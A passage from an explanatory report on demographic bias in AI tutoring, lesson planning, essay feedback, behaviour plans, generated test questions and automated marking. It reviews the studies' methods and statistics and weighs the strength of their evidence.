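A third LLM judged whether each of the tutor's turns recognised the student's mistake, withheld the answer, broke the problem into steps, gave the student something concrete to do next, and corrected mistakes in a suitable tone. Three people also labelled 180 turns, and the judge's agreement with them ranged from 0.79 to 1.00 across the five criteria.

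The researchers compared two descriptions at a time, question by question, with a measure called the rank-biserial correlation, r. They ranked the differences between the two scores from smallest to largest, ignoring which student did better. W⁺ is the sum of the ranks where the first student got the better tutoring, and W⁻ is the sum where the second did:

r = (W⁺ − W⁻) ÷ (W⁺ + W⁻)

Suppose that on three questions the first student's score is higher by 0.2, lower by 0.1 and higher by 0.3. Ranked by size, these differences are 2, 1 and 3, so W⁺ is 5, W⁻ is 1 and r is about 0.67. The value of r would be close to 0 if neither student had an advantage, and 1 if the first student scored higher on every question, even by a tiny amount, so it measures the consistency of an advantage more than its size. Zhao and colleagues treat values of 0.10 or more, in either direction, as meaningful.

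The largest gaps were in physics and involved first language and immigration. DeepSeek-R1-70B's average gap was 0.281 for first language and 0.216 for immigration, and GPT-5-mini's was 0.206 for first language. Gaps for gender and income were smaller. In maths, the student descriptions mostly affected how well the tutors broke problems into steps and suggested what to do next. In physics and chemistry, they mostly affected the tone of corrections.

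These figures are averages of absolute values, so they have the same weakness as MAB. A tutor that ignored the description would still have an average r above zero, because chance would make each r slightly positive or negative, and taking absolute values removes the minus signs. With 150 questions, the number GPT-5-mini taught in physics, chance alone would give an average of about 0.075. That average would be higher if many pairs tied, or for points that apply only when the student has made a mistake, such as tone. The 0.10 threshold is therefore barely above chance for GPT-5-mini. DeepSeek taught the full set of physics questions, so chance is less likely to explain its 0.281 unless most of its pairs tied.

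Absolute values also don't show the direction of a difference. A value of 0.281 for first language could mean that non-native speakers got worse tutoring than native speakers, better tutoring, or tutoring that was better on some points and worse on others. It shows that the tutor responded to the description, which breaks equal treatment, but not which group was worse off.

More capable models weren't clearly fairer. Llama 3.1 8B, which the researchers call the weakest tutor, exceeded the 0.10 threshold in only one of twelve combinations of subject and student detail, while Qwen2.5-7B exceeded it in seven. The other tutors' results showed no clear relationship to capability. Five models are too few to establish that capability and fairness are unrelated, and Llama may have had an advantage because the same model played the student.

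### Does training a model to teach make it fairer?

One of the five tutors, TutorRL-7B, is a version of Qwen2.5-7B further trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and a scoring rule rewards the better ones. Here the rule rewarded good teaching, such as guiding students without giving away the answer. Comparing the two models shows how this training affected bias. The table gives the average size of r, and lower values mean more equal treatment.

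| What the gap concerns | Before (Qwen2.5-7B) | After (TutorRL-7B) |
|---|---|---|
| Tone of corrections, physics | 0.294 | 0.163 |
| Tone of corrections, chemistry | 0.159 | 0.104 |
| Keeping back the answer, chemistry | 0.121 | 0.045 |
| Recognising mistakes, physics | 0.150 | 0.212 |
| Recognising mistakes, maths | 0.102 | 0.165 |
| First language, maths | 0.069 | 0.144 |
| First language, chemistry | 0.114 | 0.177 |
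| First language, physics | 0.081 | 0.137 |

The training made the tutor's tone more equal but its recognition of mistakes less equal, and the gap for first language grew in all three subjects. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the training shifted the bias instead of removing it, and suggest that new teaching behaviours give the model new ways to treat students differently. For example, a tutor that gives hints can give better hints to some students than to others, which can't happen if it only states the answer.

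This is a single comparison between two small models, and some of the smaller changes could be due to chance. Still, it shows that a company can't assume a model tuned for teaching is fairer than the general model it started from. A developer could add equal treatment to the scoring rule, but the researchers didn't test that.

### Lesson plans for "successful" and "struggling" schools

A teacher asking for a lesson plan is more likely to describe the school than a single student. Rubel and Goidel (2026), in *ChatGPT’s Pedagogical Approach and the Potential for Hidden Curriculum*, asked ChatGPT-4 in December 2024 for five eighth-grade lessons on probability. One prompt didn't describe the school. Another described a "successful school" with high state maths scores, whose graduates all go on to four-year colleges. A third described a "struggling school" with low scores, where most graduates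 don't. All three prompts described the students as being at grade level. The researchers ran each prompt three times, which gave them 45 lesson plans, and sorted the 368 verbs in the instructions to the teacher.

| Teacher's action | No description | "Successful" | "Struggling" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show or explain | 58% | 47% | 43% |
| Discuss or draw out ideas | 34% | 29% | 28% |
| Monitor, support or assess | 5% | 18% | 18% |
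| Encourage or build a good atmosphere | 0% | 1% | 8% |
| Manage the class | 3% | 6% | 4% |

In the table, the share of discussion was almost the same for both schools, and the teacher explained slightly less at the "struggling" one. Rubel and Goidel had wondered whether that school would instead get more teacher-led lessons and less discussion, as critics have long described in schools for poor children. Monitoring rose equally for both schools, so that change may come from having any description of the school in the prompt.

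The units differed most clearly in content and encouragement. Two of the three units for the "successful" school included advanced topics that no other unit had, such as formal set notation and the rule for adding the probabilities of events that can happen together. Only that school's students presented their findings. The plans for the "struggling" school told teachers to celebrate progress and spark curiosity, and had more quizzes and review games. Encouragement is not harmful in itself, but it came with less mathematics, even though the students were described in the prompt as working at the same level.

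The evidence is weak. Even if the prompt had no effect on which two of the nine units contained advanced topics, both would have been for the "successful" school about one time in twelve. The test on the verbs was highly significant (p < 0.001), but it treated all 368 verbs as independent, although they came from only nine units. "Struggling" is a more negative word than "successful", and Rubel and Goidel acknowledge that the model may have responded to the tone instead of the kind of school.

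The results still give teachers a reason to describe students' skills and leave out labels, as the fifth-grade teacher in Texas does. A teacher who writes "struggling school" in a prompt may have to check whether the unit still covers everything her students are supposed to learn.

### When the prompt only hints at who the student is

Most of these audits stated the student's group outright, but a name or writing style can also hint at it. Zhao and colleagues gave the tutors only a name that suggested a gender, an ethnicity or both.

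Names alone changed the tutoring in physics, where the average r was about 0.14, compared with about 0.07 in maths and chemistry. Names that differed in both gender and ethnicity had the largest effect on most tutors. Llama 3.1 8B, whose tutoring varied least when the prompt stated the student's group, reached an r of 0.205 in physics with such names. GPT-5-mini, by contrast, responded less to names than to stated descriptions. A test that uses only names or only stated descriptions could therefore rank the models in the wrong order.

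Wrong information about a student's gender may also widen the gender gap. In another test, the student stated a gender and the tutor's prompt either matched or contradicted it. In 11 of 15 combinations of tutor and subject, the gap was larger when the prompt contradicted the student. For Qwen2.5-7B in maths, it rose from 0.073 to 0.238. The tutors may have been reacting to the contradiction itself, but the same contradiction would arise if a school's records listed the wrong gender for a student.

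Students can also give hints about who they are. *Evaluating an AI Tutor for Bias Across Different Foundation Models* (Vinodh, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports an audit of a working product rather than a general chatbot. The product, LiveHint AI, is a tutor that takes students step by step through problems from maths courses by Carnegie Learning, a US company. The company's head of AI engineering appears to describe the same audit in Digital Promise's *How We Respond to the Unique Challenges of AI in EdTech Development* (2025).

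The students were again simulated, but the hints about who they were came from their own messages instead of a teacher's description. According to Digital Promise, the researchers changed a baseline message by adding "I am Spanish", switching it from American to Indian English, or putting in typos and slang. Real students write like this, so the test is closer to everyday use than a prompt that states a student's income. The researchers ran the tutor on several underlying models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which responded differently to the same changes. A company that replaces the model behind its tutor would therefore need to run the audit again.

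## Do feedback and behaviour plans change with race, gender or disability?

*Marked Pedagogies* (Tan, Phalen and Demszky, 2026) reports in full the Stanford experiment mentioned earlier, in which LLMs' comments on the same essay changed with the description of the writer, often in line with stereotypes. The researchers took 600 persuasive essays by eighth graders from a public collection. Half were letters to a principal about whether to make community service compulsory, and half argued that a face-shaped landform on Mars is natural. The researchers had GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B each comment on particular passages in the role of a middle school English teacher.

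The researchers kept the prompt the same except for one added sentence, such as "The student is Asian" or "The student is unmotivated to succeed in this class". They ran every essay with each description and with none. They compared Black, Hispanic and Asian students with white students, girls with boys, and unmotivated or low-achieving students with motivated or high-achieving ones. The baseline for English learners and students with a learning disability was feedback written without any description.

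### Comparing the words

The runs produced about 31,000 sets of comments, so the researchers compared them by counting words. A word's odds are the number of times it appears divided by the number of all the other words. For each word, they divided its odds in one group's feedback by its odds in the other's, took the logarithm, and divided the result by its standard error:

z = ln(odds in one group's feedback ÷ odds in the other's) ÷ standard error

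Suppose "powerful" appears 60 times in 50,000 words of feedback for Black students and 20 times in 50,000 words for white students. The odds of the word appearing are three times as high in the feedback for Black students. Dividing the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1, by its standard error, about 0.26, gives a z of about 4.3. If the counts were 6 and 2, the odds ratio would be the same, but z would be only about 1.3, because such small counts could easily differ by chance. The researchers also adjusted the counts using each word's frequency in both sets combined, which keeps rare words from producing extreme ratios.

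They kept words that appeared at least 30 times and had a z above 1.96 or below −1.96. About one word in twenty would pass that z threshold by chance, so they also required a word to pass in more than one model. They then removed words about the essay topics and listed the top 20 for each description. This table shows some of these words.

| Student described as | More common in the feedback | Less common in the feedback |
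|---|---|---|
| Black | powerful, great, experience, stereotype | evidence, claim, unclear, grammar |
| Hispanic | family, cultural, English, vocabulary | evidence, argument, reasoning |
| Asian | respect, culture, academic, polished | evidence, claim, vague, confusing |
| Female | love, empathy, feel, wonderful | specific, claim, detail, data |
| English learner | spelling, verb, tense, mistake | evidence, argument, reasoning |
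| Learning disability | try, easier, shorter, simpler | analysis, argument, reasoning |
| Unmotivated | let's, great, love, interesting | clarity, structure, nuanced |
| Low-achieving | spelling, error, unclear, avoid | consider, potential, compelling |

### What the comments were like

Students described as Black got more praise and more suggestions to write about their own experience. One GPT-3.5 comment suggested that the writer consider how community service could "empower you and your peers as young Black leaders". Students described as White were more often told to avoid the first person and to add evidence from the article. Both kinds of advice can be good, but a student writing about a rock formation on Mars needs the second kind.

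When the writers of the same essays were described as English learners, the feedback moved from argument to grammar and spelling. English learners may need help with verb tenses, but any weakness in the argument was still there. Students described only as Hispanic got similar corrections, though the description gave no information about their English.

Several of the published comments correct the same mistake, a lower-case "i". GPT-4o told a student presented as an English learner that capitalising it was an important rule of English grammar, and told a student presented as Asian to do it "to show self-respect and attention to detail". Comments for girls more often expressed feelings, and GPT-3.5 once referred to "girls like us".

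Feedback for low achievers was brief and corrective, while feedback for high achievers invited them to expand their ideas and consider counterarguments. The essays in each pair were identical, so the difference in feedback came from the label alone, not from unclear sentences that may have needed fixing first.

### How much of the feedback changed?

Tan and colleagues measured these shifts by calculating the share of words in the feedback that came from each top-20 list, excluding common words and words about the topic. Stating that the student was Black raised the "Black" list's share from about 1.0% to 2.9%. The corresponding share rose from 4.9% to 8.7% for the English-learner list and from 5.8% to 10.1% for the "unmotivated" list, but only from 6.1% to 6.7% for the "female" list.

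These increases are partly a result of the method, because the researchers chose words that were more common in this feedback and then counted them in the same feedback. Choosing the words from half of the essays and counting them in the other half would have been a stricter test. The racial word lists also depended heavily on the essay topic. Only 24–38% of the top words for identity descriptions were the same for both assignments, compared with 63–72% for achievement, learning needs and motivation, though the researchers note that many of the words that didn't match were near-synonyms.

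Word counts also can't show directly that a model withheld criticism. If a model kept every criticism and added two sentences of praise, "evidence" would make up a smaller share of the words. Nobody counted the problems each comment pointed out, so the claim that some groups got less criticism relies partly on the researchers' own reading of the comments.

The prompt asked for feedback that would "best address the student's needs", which may have strengthened the effect by making a sentence about race look like information about those needs. Real products use similar language about personalisation, though, so the test isn't unrealistic.

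Even without a description, 10.6% of the counted words came from the low-achievers' list, which suggests that the default feedback already focused heavily on correction. In *From Sentence-Corrections to Deeper Dialogue*, Mah, Tan and colleagues identified feedback practices that highly skilled teachers used and LLMs did not.

The four models are old, and Sparks notes that the study left out newer ones such as ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. On gender, *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* tested six models in 2025, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, on another 600 student essays. Stating the writer's gender affected only the GPT and Llama models. Their feedback tended to leave male writers more choice and was more controlling towards female writers. In the Stanford lists, however, girls saw more hedged words such as "consider" and "may", so the two studies disagree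 about how models respond to gender.

### Names have a weaker effect

Tan and colleagues also replaced the descriptions with names such as Lakisha, Juan and Emily. Feedback used more words from the "Black" list when the name was Black-associated, and slightly more from the "learning disability" and "unmotivated" lists when the name wasn't white or wasn't male. These effects were smaller and less consistent than those of stated descriptions. The essay writer's actual background had even smaller effects, often about a tenth as large as those of a stated description.

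Tests outside education give mixed results for names too. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), a medical audit, cites a study of 14.8 million prompts in which different hints at the same group had only partly overlapping effects on the output. It also cites a replication that varied only the names in hiring, lending and medical triage. None of the 36 preregistered comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Asking for a rating instead of a ranking changed the results about as much as the names did.

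This is mildly reassuring for a teacher who pastes in an essay with a name at the top, but a feedback tool may receive much more than a name. Tan and colleagues point out that schools connect such tools to learning-management systems, which can hold records of students' demographics, learning needs and past achievement. The tool could therefore have a student's race even if the teacher never types it in.

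### Why praise can hold a student back

A student whose feedback only praises his powerful voice has no reason to change anything, so he will probably repeat the same faults in his next essay. He doesn't see the more critical comments his classmates get, so he can't tell that his own feedback lacks anything. He may find out only when an examiner who doesn't know him marks his work.

Human teachers' feedback varied with students' race before chatbots existed. *Students' Race and Teachers' Social Support Affect the Positive Feedback Bias* (Harber, Gorman and colleagues, 2012) found that white teachers praised a badly written essay more and criticised it less when they thought the writer was Black or Latino than when they thought the writer was white. According to Live Science's *'Positive Bias' May Be Hurting Minority Students*, the researchers had made up the essay, and the 113 teachers came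 from two districts in the New York area, one white and middle-class, the other working-class and racially mixed. Rutgers' *Are Some Teachers Hurting Students With Too Much Praise?* adds that the teachers expected the student to read their comments.

Education Week (2012) reported that the researchers thought the teachers were overcompensating to avoid seeming biased. Harber warned that many minority students might not be getting feedback that "stimulates intellectual growth". The inference is reasonable, but the student was invented, so the experiment couldn't measure any effect on learning. Praise can also help a discouraged student keep going, and it does harm mainly when it replaces advice.

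Teachers and models may behave similarly for different reasons. A teacher may worry about looking racist, but a model has no reputation to protect. Tan and colleagues suggest that models learned the habit from text written by people. Tuning meant to prevent offensive answers might also encourage praise, but neither explanation has been tested directly.

Models' biases don't always match human ones. *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' ratings of students from different groups with their ratings of "a student". When the models had little other information, low-income students scored up to 0.59 points lower in graduation planning, which matches teachers' lower expectations of poorer students. But African American girls scored 0.37 points higher in college counselling, where research has found that people underestimate Black students.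 A school therefore can't predict a model's bias just from how teachers tend to behave.

### Behaviour plans for Annie, Lakeesha and Kareem

A behaviour plan sets out how staff should respond when a student disrupts lessons or becomes aggressive. Common Sense Media (2025) assessed four AI teacher assistants: Gemini in Google Classroom, Khanmigo's Teacher Assistant, Curipod and MagicSchool. It rated the category a "moderate risk" and advised against using the tools for behaviour plans.

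Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* describes a test of the behaviour-plan tools in Gemini and MagicSchool. Testers submitted the same description of an aggressive student who struggled with reading, using white-associated names 50 times and Black-associated names 50 times. Each set was half male and half female names. Chalkbeat reports that the plans for Black-associated names were more punitive overall.

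For Annie, Gemini recommended "consistent non-escalating responses" to aggression and consistent positive reinforcement. For Lakeesha, it recommended "immediate" responses, with positive reinforcement for "desired behaviors". For Kareem, it recommended clear expectations and teaching replacement behaviours, but did not mention reinforcement or how to respond to aggression. None of these phrases is harsh in itself, but small differences could add up, because US schools already suspend Black students more often than white students and punish them more severely for loosely defined offences such as "disruptive behavior".

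Google and MagicSchool both said they couldn't reproduce the result, but Google turned off the Classroom shortcut that suggested generating behaviour strategies while it did more testing. MagicSchool said it tells users not to enter students' names, which would prevent this kind of bias if teachers followed the instruction.

Both sides could be reporting their results accurately. Suppose the tool recommended positive reinforcement in 60% of plans for white-associated names and 50% of plans for Black-associated names. A test with 50 plans per group would find a statistically significant difference only about one time in six, and a reliable test would need nearly 400 plans per group. The companies may also have used different names, or a model that had changed since the original test. Chalkbeat quotes phrases from three plans but gives no rates, so the size of the gap is unclear. The original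 test is weaker evidence than the essay experiment, although its prompts are closer to what a teacher would type.

### Lessons and other documents

*Are AI Teacher Assistants Reliable?* (Prothero, 2025) reports that the assessment also found problems in lesson content. Tools presented one-sided views as fact, and when testers asked MagicSchool for a picture of a "thug", it produced religious images of Jesus. A teacher would notice those images at once. *What Are the Risks of AI Assistants for Teachers?* (Government Technology, 2025) reports that, according to the assessment, many tools had become better at avoiding obvious stereotypes and misinformation, but subtler stereotypes remained.

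Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), a review of the school version of Gemini, found the same split that January. Gemini challenged obvious stereotypes in users' questions, but when a tester asked for fifth-grade fraction problems with an African context, it set them all in villages. It also drafted notices removing students from school without the information such a decision requires. The review didn't repeat the test with names, so it can't settle the dispute over behaviour plans.

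### Why one plan looks fine

Robbie Torney, who led the work at Common Sense Media, told Prothero that the plans for Black-associated names looked "pretty good" when he read them individually. He saw the differences only when he compared all of them with all the plans for white-associated names.

In another test, reported in *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), researchers used Khanmigo's tool for drafting IEPs in July 2024 and changed only the student's race. In the 69 plans they analysed, the tool recommended small-group or one-to-one teaching for 81% of white students, 43% of Hispanic students and 28% of Black students. It recommended consistent routines, which the researchers classed as a way to reduce misbehaviour, for 5% of white students and 60% of Black students. Every plan included rewards for good behaviour and maths activities involving movement. The researchers typed the student's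 race into the box meant for a disability, which few teachers would do, so the exact percentages may not apply to normal use.

Suppose a teacher gets a plan for a Black student that leaves out small-group teaching. The plan isn't obviously wrong, since about one in five of the plans for white students left it out too. Even if a white classmate's plan includes it, she can't tell whether race made the difference, because differences in the children's reading, their behaviour or what she typed about them could also explain it.

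An experienced teacher could therefore check every plan, correct the mistakes and approve each one for good reasons, but the Black students in her school could still get less teaching and more behaviour management.

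## Are generated tests and AI marks fair?

A test question is unfair if it is harder for one group of students than for another that knows the subject equally well. Testing specialists have had a method for finding such questions since the 1970s, but it requires results from far more students than a teacher has. A mark is unfair if it depends on who the student is, or on how they write when the task is meant to test something else. This is harder to check because AI marks are usually compared with marks from people, who may be biased themselves.

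### How to check a question for bias

A gap between two groups' results on a question doesn't prove bias, since one group may have learned more of the subject. Specialists therefore look for differential item functioning (DIF), where a question is harder for one group than for another among students of the same overall ability. They usually measure ability by total test score.

Suppose 100 boys and 100 girls all have the same total score, and 60 of the boys and 45 of the girls answer one question correctly. The boys' odds of a correct answer are 60 ÷ 40 = 1.5 and the girls' are 45 ÷ 55, or about 0.82, so the odds ratio is about 1.83. The Mantel-Haenszel statistic puts this on a standard scale:

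MH = −2.35 × ln(odds ratio) = −2.35 × 0.606 ≈ −1.42

The minus sign means the question favours the group expected to have an advantage, here the boys. On the scale that Maeda and Lu (2025) describe in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, DIF is negligible below 1 in either direction, moderate from 1 to 1.5 and large from 1.5 upwards. To count as moderate, the value must also differ significantly from zero, and with 100 students per group −1.42 just does. To count as large, its size must be significantly greater than 1.

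A real analysis combines results from students at every level of ability. At each level, it multiplies the number of boys who were right by the number of girls who were wrong, and divides by the number of students at that level. It adds up these results and divides the total by the same sum for girls who were right and boys who were wrong. Say that among students with a higher total score, 80 of 100 boys and 70 of 100 girls answer correctly. This level adds 12 to the first sum and 7 to the second, so the pooled odds ratio is (16.5 + 12) ÷ (9 + 7), or about 1.78, and MH is about −1.36.

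A flag is a reason to examine a question, not proof that it is unfair. Maeda and Lu analysed about 42,000 English and maths questions from US state tests, and about 6% reached the threshold of 1 for gender, although the question writers had followed fairness guidelines. Many of the words associated with DIF belonged to topics the tests were supposed to cover. If one group does worse in geometry than in the rest of maths, every geometry question might be flagged, but removing geometry would make the maths test worse.

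DIF also misses bias that affects a whole test, because the best available measure of ability is often the test itself, as *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (2018) points out. If every maths question used needlessly difficult English, students still learning the language would lose marks on all of them. They would know more maths than classmates with the same total, but no single question would stand out.

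### What happened when students took generated tests

The most direct comparison is *Using Large Language Models for Automatic Item Generation*, a study from Poland in which Muszyński, Plisiecki and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write maths and science questions in Polish. In autumn 2024, they mixed 96 of these with 96 real questions from TIMSS, an international test, and gave them to 1,201 fourth-graders. The researchers removed duplicates and questions with obvious errors, and took a third of the set from questions that experts had rated well, but they edited the questions very little.

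Four questions, all in science, showed gender DIF. Two were generated and two came from TIMSS, so the generated questions did no worse than the TIMSS ones on this check. The three about electrical conductivity favoured boys, and the one about staying healthy favoured girls. But only about 300 children answered each question, and the researchers applied a strict correction for testing so many questions, so they would have missed smaller gaps. They tested only for gender DIF and excluded children who weren't native Polish speakers.

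The generated questions did worse in other ways. Of the 48 generated science questions, 32 had at least one statistical problem, compared with 19 of the 48 from TIMSS, and 13 of the generated ones were too difficult for the age group. On four generated questions across the two subjects, children with more ability were less likely to answer correctly, which penalises those who know the material. GPT-4o also wrote a question about the biggest number that can be added to 84 to give a multiple of 4. No such number exists, but GPT-4o answered 4 when the researchers gave it the question.

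In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test*, Wróblewska, Grabek and colleagues (2025) gave 45 students 22 questions that GPT-4o had written for a university course. A DIF check flagged two of the questions, but it compared stronger students with weaker ones, so it did not test for bias by gender, ethnicity or first language. A sample of 45 students would be too small for that anyway.

Isley, Gilbert and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger trial in *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams*. They had an LLM repeatedly criticise and rewrite its own questions, then tried them on nearly 1,700 students in 91 US college classes. The questions performed about as well as expert-written ones from standardised exams. However, a few questions can be harder for one group of students even when the questions do well on average.

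Other recent studies looked mainly at difficulty, which matters when students take different versions of a test. *A Psychometric Comparison of Faculty-Authored and Large Language Model-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions* found that 13 of 30 unedited Claude questions on root-canal dentistry were easy, compared with 3 of 30 written by teaching staff. *Human-Edited Generative AI-Assisted Multiple-Choice Questions in Postgraduate Family Medicine*, a study from Singapore, found that the AI-assisted questions were harder. Doctors correctly answered an average of 19.1 AI-assisted questions and 21.1 educator-written ones.

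A teacher who generates one quiz for Monday's class and another for Tuesday's could give different marks to students who know the same amount if one quiz is harder. Asking the model to match the difficulty may not help. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) compared models' estimates with real results on a reading and writing test, and GPT-5.4 tended to underestimate how hard the questions were.

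The teacher's chatbot account can also affect the test. Lambert and Jones, in *STEM item generation*, had ChatGPT-4o write 100 introductory biology questions for each of several combinations of user and prompt. Most were accurate, but the users' earlier chats affected which topics the questions covered and what the chatbot treated as "culture". Requests for culturally relevant questions often produced only token mentions of a culture. The correct answers also weren't spread randomly over the options. If B were right in 40% of four-option questions, a student who always guessed B would score 40%, instead of the 25% expected if answers were placed randomly.

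### Why a teacher's quiz never gets this check

Maeda and Lu say a DIF analysis needs hundreds, if not thousands, of students per group for each question. The classes in Isley and colleagues' trial averaged fewer than 19 students each. If 12 of 20 boys and 9 of 20 girls answer a question correctly, the odds ratio is still 1.83 and MH is still −1.42, but a gap of that size could easily be chance, so the analysis does not flag the question. A ten-question quiz is also a poor measure of ability, and next week's quiz will have new questions.

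Even specialists can have too few students to check a test for bias. *Gender Fairness within the Force Concept Inventory* (2017) found eight questions with large gender differential item functioning (DIF) in a physics test written by people. Six of them favoured men. Two other samples had too few women for an accurate check.

Simulated test takers are a poor substitute for real ones. In *Auditing Item Fairness With AI-Simulated Personas*, four LLMs filled in a depression questionnaire while playing people from different groups. Their answers showed differential item functioning (DIF) by gender, but the pattern differed from the one in human data. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (2026) asked ten models to estimate the difficulty of questions from Brazil's national secondary school exam. Adding details about the learner's background changed the estimates slightly and erratically,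 and the changes didn't consistently match real gaps in performance.

Software that analyzes only the wording does somewhat better. Maeda and Lu's model explained between 4% and 32% of the variation in DIF, depending on which groups they compared. That might be enough to flag questions for review, but not to show that the rest are fair. A company that gave the same generated question to thousands of students could run the full check, but a tool that writes new questions for every class will never collect enough answers to any one question to do so.

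### Do AI marks depend on how a student writes?

Fewer teachers use AI for marking than for making materials, but a mark can directly affect a student's record. In the Stanford essay experiment, written comments changed when the description of the writer changed. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (Jadhav, Danve and Shaw, 2026) tested whether marks change when only the style of the work changes.

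They wrote 20 good answers each in maths, programming and essay writing. They rewrote every answer with grammar mistakes, in informal language ("u gotta subtract 5 from both sides") and with phrasing typical of non-native speakers. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B marked all the versions out of 10, with instructions not to penalise grammar, spelling, informal language or non-standard English. The table shows how many points essays lost on average.

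| Style of the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar mistakes | 0.60 | 0.30 |

In maths and programming, writing style made little difference to the marks. Only one of the 12 comparisons was significant, with Qwen taking 0.40 points off maths answers with non-native phrasing. Marking seems safer where an answer is clearly right or wrong. However, the test included only good answers, and both models gave most of the maths answers nearly full marks, so it doesn't show how they would mark a half-right answer in informal English.

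Jadhav and colleagues report a Cohen's d of 4.25 for informal essays marked by Llama. This d is the average loss, 1.9 points, divided by how much the loss varied from essay to essay, about 0.45 points. It is so large because Llama took a similar amount off nearly every informal essay.

The researchers wrote every version of the essays themselves, and an informal version of an argument may also be less precise, so some of the lost points could reflect a real loss of clarity. This problem is hard to avoid. Still, a teacher can't assume that an LLM will ignore style when told to.

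### Essays by speakers of 11 languages

In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) tested an AI marker on 12,100 real essays written in 2006 and 2007 by people taking the TOEFL, a test of English for university admission. The essays include 1,100 from speakers of each of 11 languages. The marker was Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, which Gayed had trained further on 480 other marked essays. The public data give only the human raters' band for each essay, which is low, medium or high. The model chose the same band for 78% of the essays.

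The offset in the table is how many standard deviations the model's marks were above or below its average for essays that human markers put in the same band.

| Writer's first language | Agreement, all essays | Agreement, high-band essays | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 76.5% | 85.6% | +0.55 |
| French | 75.9% | 79.3% | +0.32 |
| Spanish | 77.5% | 75.1% | +0.11 |
| Chinese | 78.5% | 57.5% | −0.23 |
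| Japanese | 79.1% | 51.6% | −0.34 |
| Korean | 79.2% | 57.7% | −0.34 |

The model moved nearly half of the Japanese speakers whom human raters put in the high band down to medium, compared with about one in seven German speakers. In the low band, it moved up just over half of the essays by speakers of European languages, but only about a third of those by East Asian speakers. Overall agreement is about the same for every language, and slightly better for Japanese than for German, so a company that published only that figure would seem to have a fair system.

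This could be bias, if the model reacts to sentence structure or ways of organising an argument that are associated with a writer's first language. It could also reflect real differences in quality within each band. The high band covers scores from 4 to 5, and human raters put 61% of the German speakers in it but only 17% of the Japanese speakers. Groups that differ so much between bands are likely to differ within them too, so the German speakers' essays in the high band may well have been nearer to 5. That probably explains part of the offset.

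Gayed ruled out the mix of native languages in the extra training as the cause of the offsets. Korean and Spanish speakers had written nearly the same number of the 480 essays, 56 and 52, but their offsets went in opposite directions. A study of a fine-tuned GPT-3.5, which Gayed cites, also found that German speakers got the most generous marks of the four groups it tested, so the pattern isn't unique to Gemma. Gayed says settling the question would require the raters' original scores or a second human marking.

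### How closely do LLM marks match human marks?

*Autoscoring Anticlimax* combines 890 results from studies in which language models marked children's short answers to the same ten questions. The studies measured agreement with human markers using quadratic weighted kappa, which counts a two-mark disagreement four times as heavily as a one-mark disagreement.

Models agreed with human markers less on reading questions than on science questions. GPT-style models, which process text from left to right, did worse than models that use the words on both sides of a given word at once. Questions that human markers found easy to mark consistently were not reliably easier for the models, so a teacher can't tell from how simple a question is whether an LLM will mark it well.

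Actual performance may be worse, because many papers that used these answers left out some of the ten questions or the standard measure of agreement. The meta-analysis doesn't compare groups of students, but it describes how models can have trouble with young children's invented spellings, which a person can often decipher. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025), a review of studies up to August 2025, found that agreement varied widely and that more research is needed on younger writers and languages other than English.

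*Autoscoring Anticlimax* also includes a small demonstration with race. ChatGPT marked the same third-grader's writing twice, giving it 1 out of 2 when it was presented as a White student's and 0 out of 2 when it was presented as a Black student's. It described the spelling and grammar errors as "several" the first time and "numerous" the second. One pair of marks isn't enough to tell bias from the ordinary randomness of a chatbot's replies, but the paper notes that the result matches earlier research, including work by Warr and colleagues (2024). Their study tested ChatGPT 3.5, which is now mainly of historical interest.

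Comparing LLM marks with human marks by race can also mislead, because LLMs tend to avoid extreme marks. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (2026) found that models gave an average of 4.00 to essays that people scored 6, and 2.15 to essays that people scored 1. If the models' marks rose steadily between those points, a group with a human average of 4 would get about 3.3, and a group with a human average of 3 would get about 2.9. The models would seem to mark the first group down by 0.7 and the second by only 0.1, even if they responded only to essay quality. A fair comparison has to match essays that got the same human mark.

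Equal treatment also requires the same AI model to mark every student's work. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found large differences in severity between models, so if a model is updated without notice, two students could get different marks for the same essay.

### When the human marks are biased

Companies and researchers usually test an automatic marker by how well it agrees with human markers. Suppose two groups of students write equally good essays that all deserve 4 out of 6, but human markers give one group 4 and the other 3.5 on average. An LLM that copied these marks exactly would get a perfect score for agreement, and new students in the second group would also lose half a mark on average. An LLM that correctly gave everybody 4 would agree less with the human marks, and an audit against those marks would report that it favours the second group.

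Training on human marks makes this worse, since the model learns the penalty. Human bias could also raise marks. The New York area teachers praised a bad essay more when they thought its writer was Black or Latino. If teachers were as lenient in their marks as these teachers were in their comments, a model trained on those marks would learn to overrate weak work by Black and Latino students.

Human markers can also reward length rather than quality. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, human marks had a correlation of 0.73 with essay length, compared with about 0.42 for a typical model's marks. The models agreed best with people on the topics where human marks depended least on length. If longer essays are better argued, the human markers are right and the models give too little credit for the better arguments. If markers are partly rewarding length itself, they penalise students who type slowly,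 and the models' lower agreement with them counts in the models' favour. Agreement figures alone can't show which is true.

An experiment like Jadhav and colleagues' mostly avoids this problem because it compares a model's marks for two versions of the same answer, so it needs no human mark. The TOEFL study can't avoid it. A second set of human raters might confirm that the German speakers' essays were better than the Japanese speakers' essays in the same band. But if those raters also preferred how German speakers organise an argument, a shared bias would look like a real difference in quality.

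## How well does it serve multilingual and disabled students?

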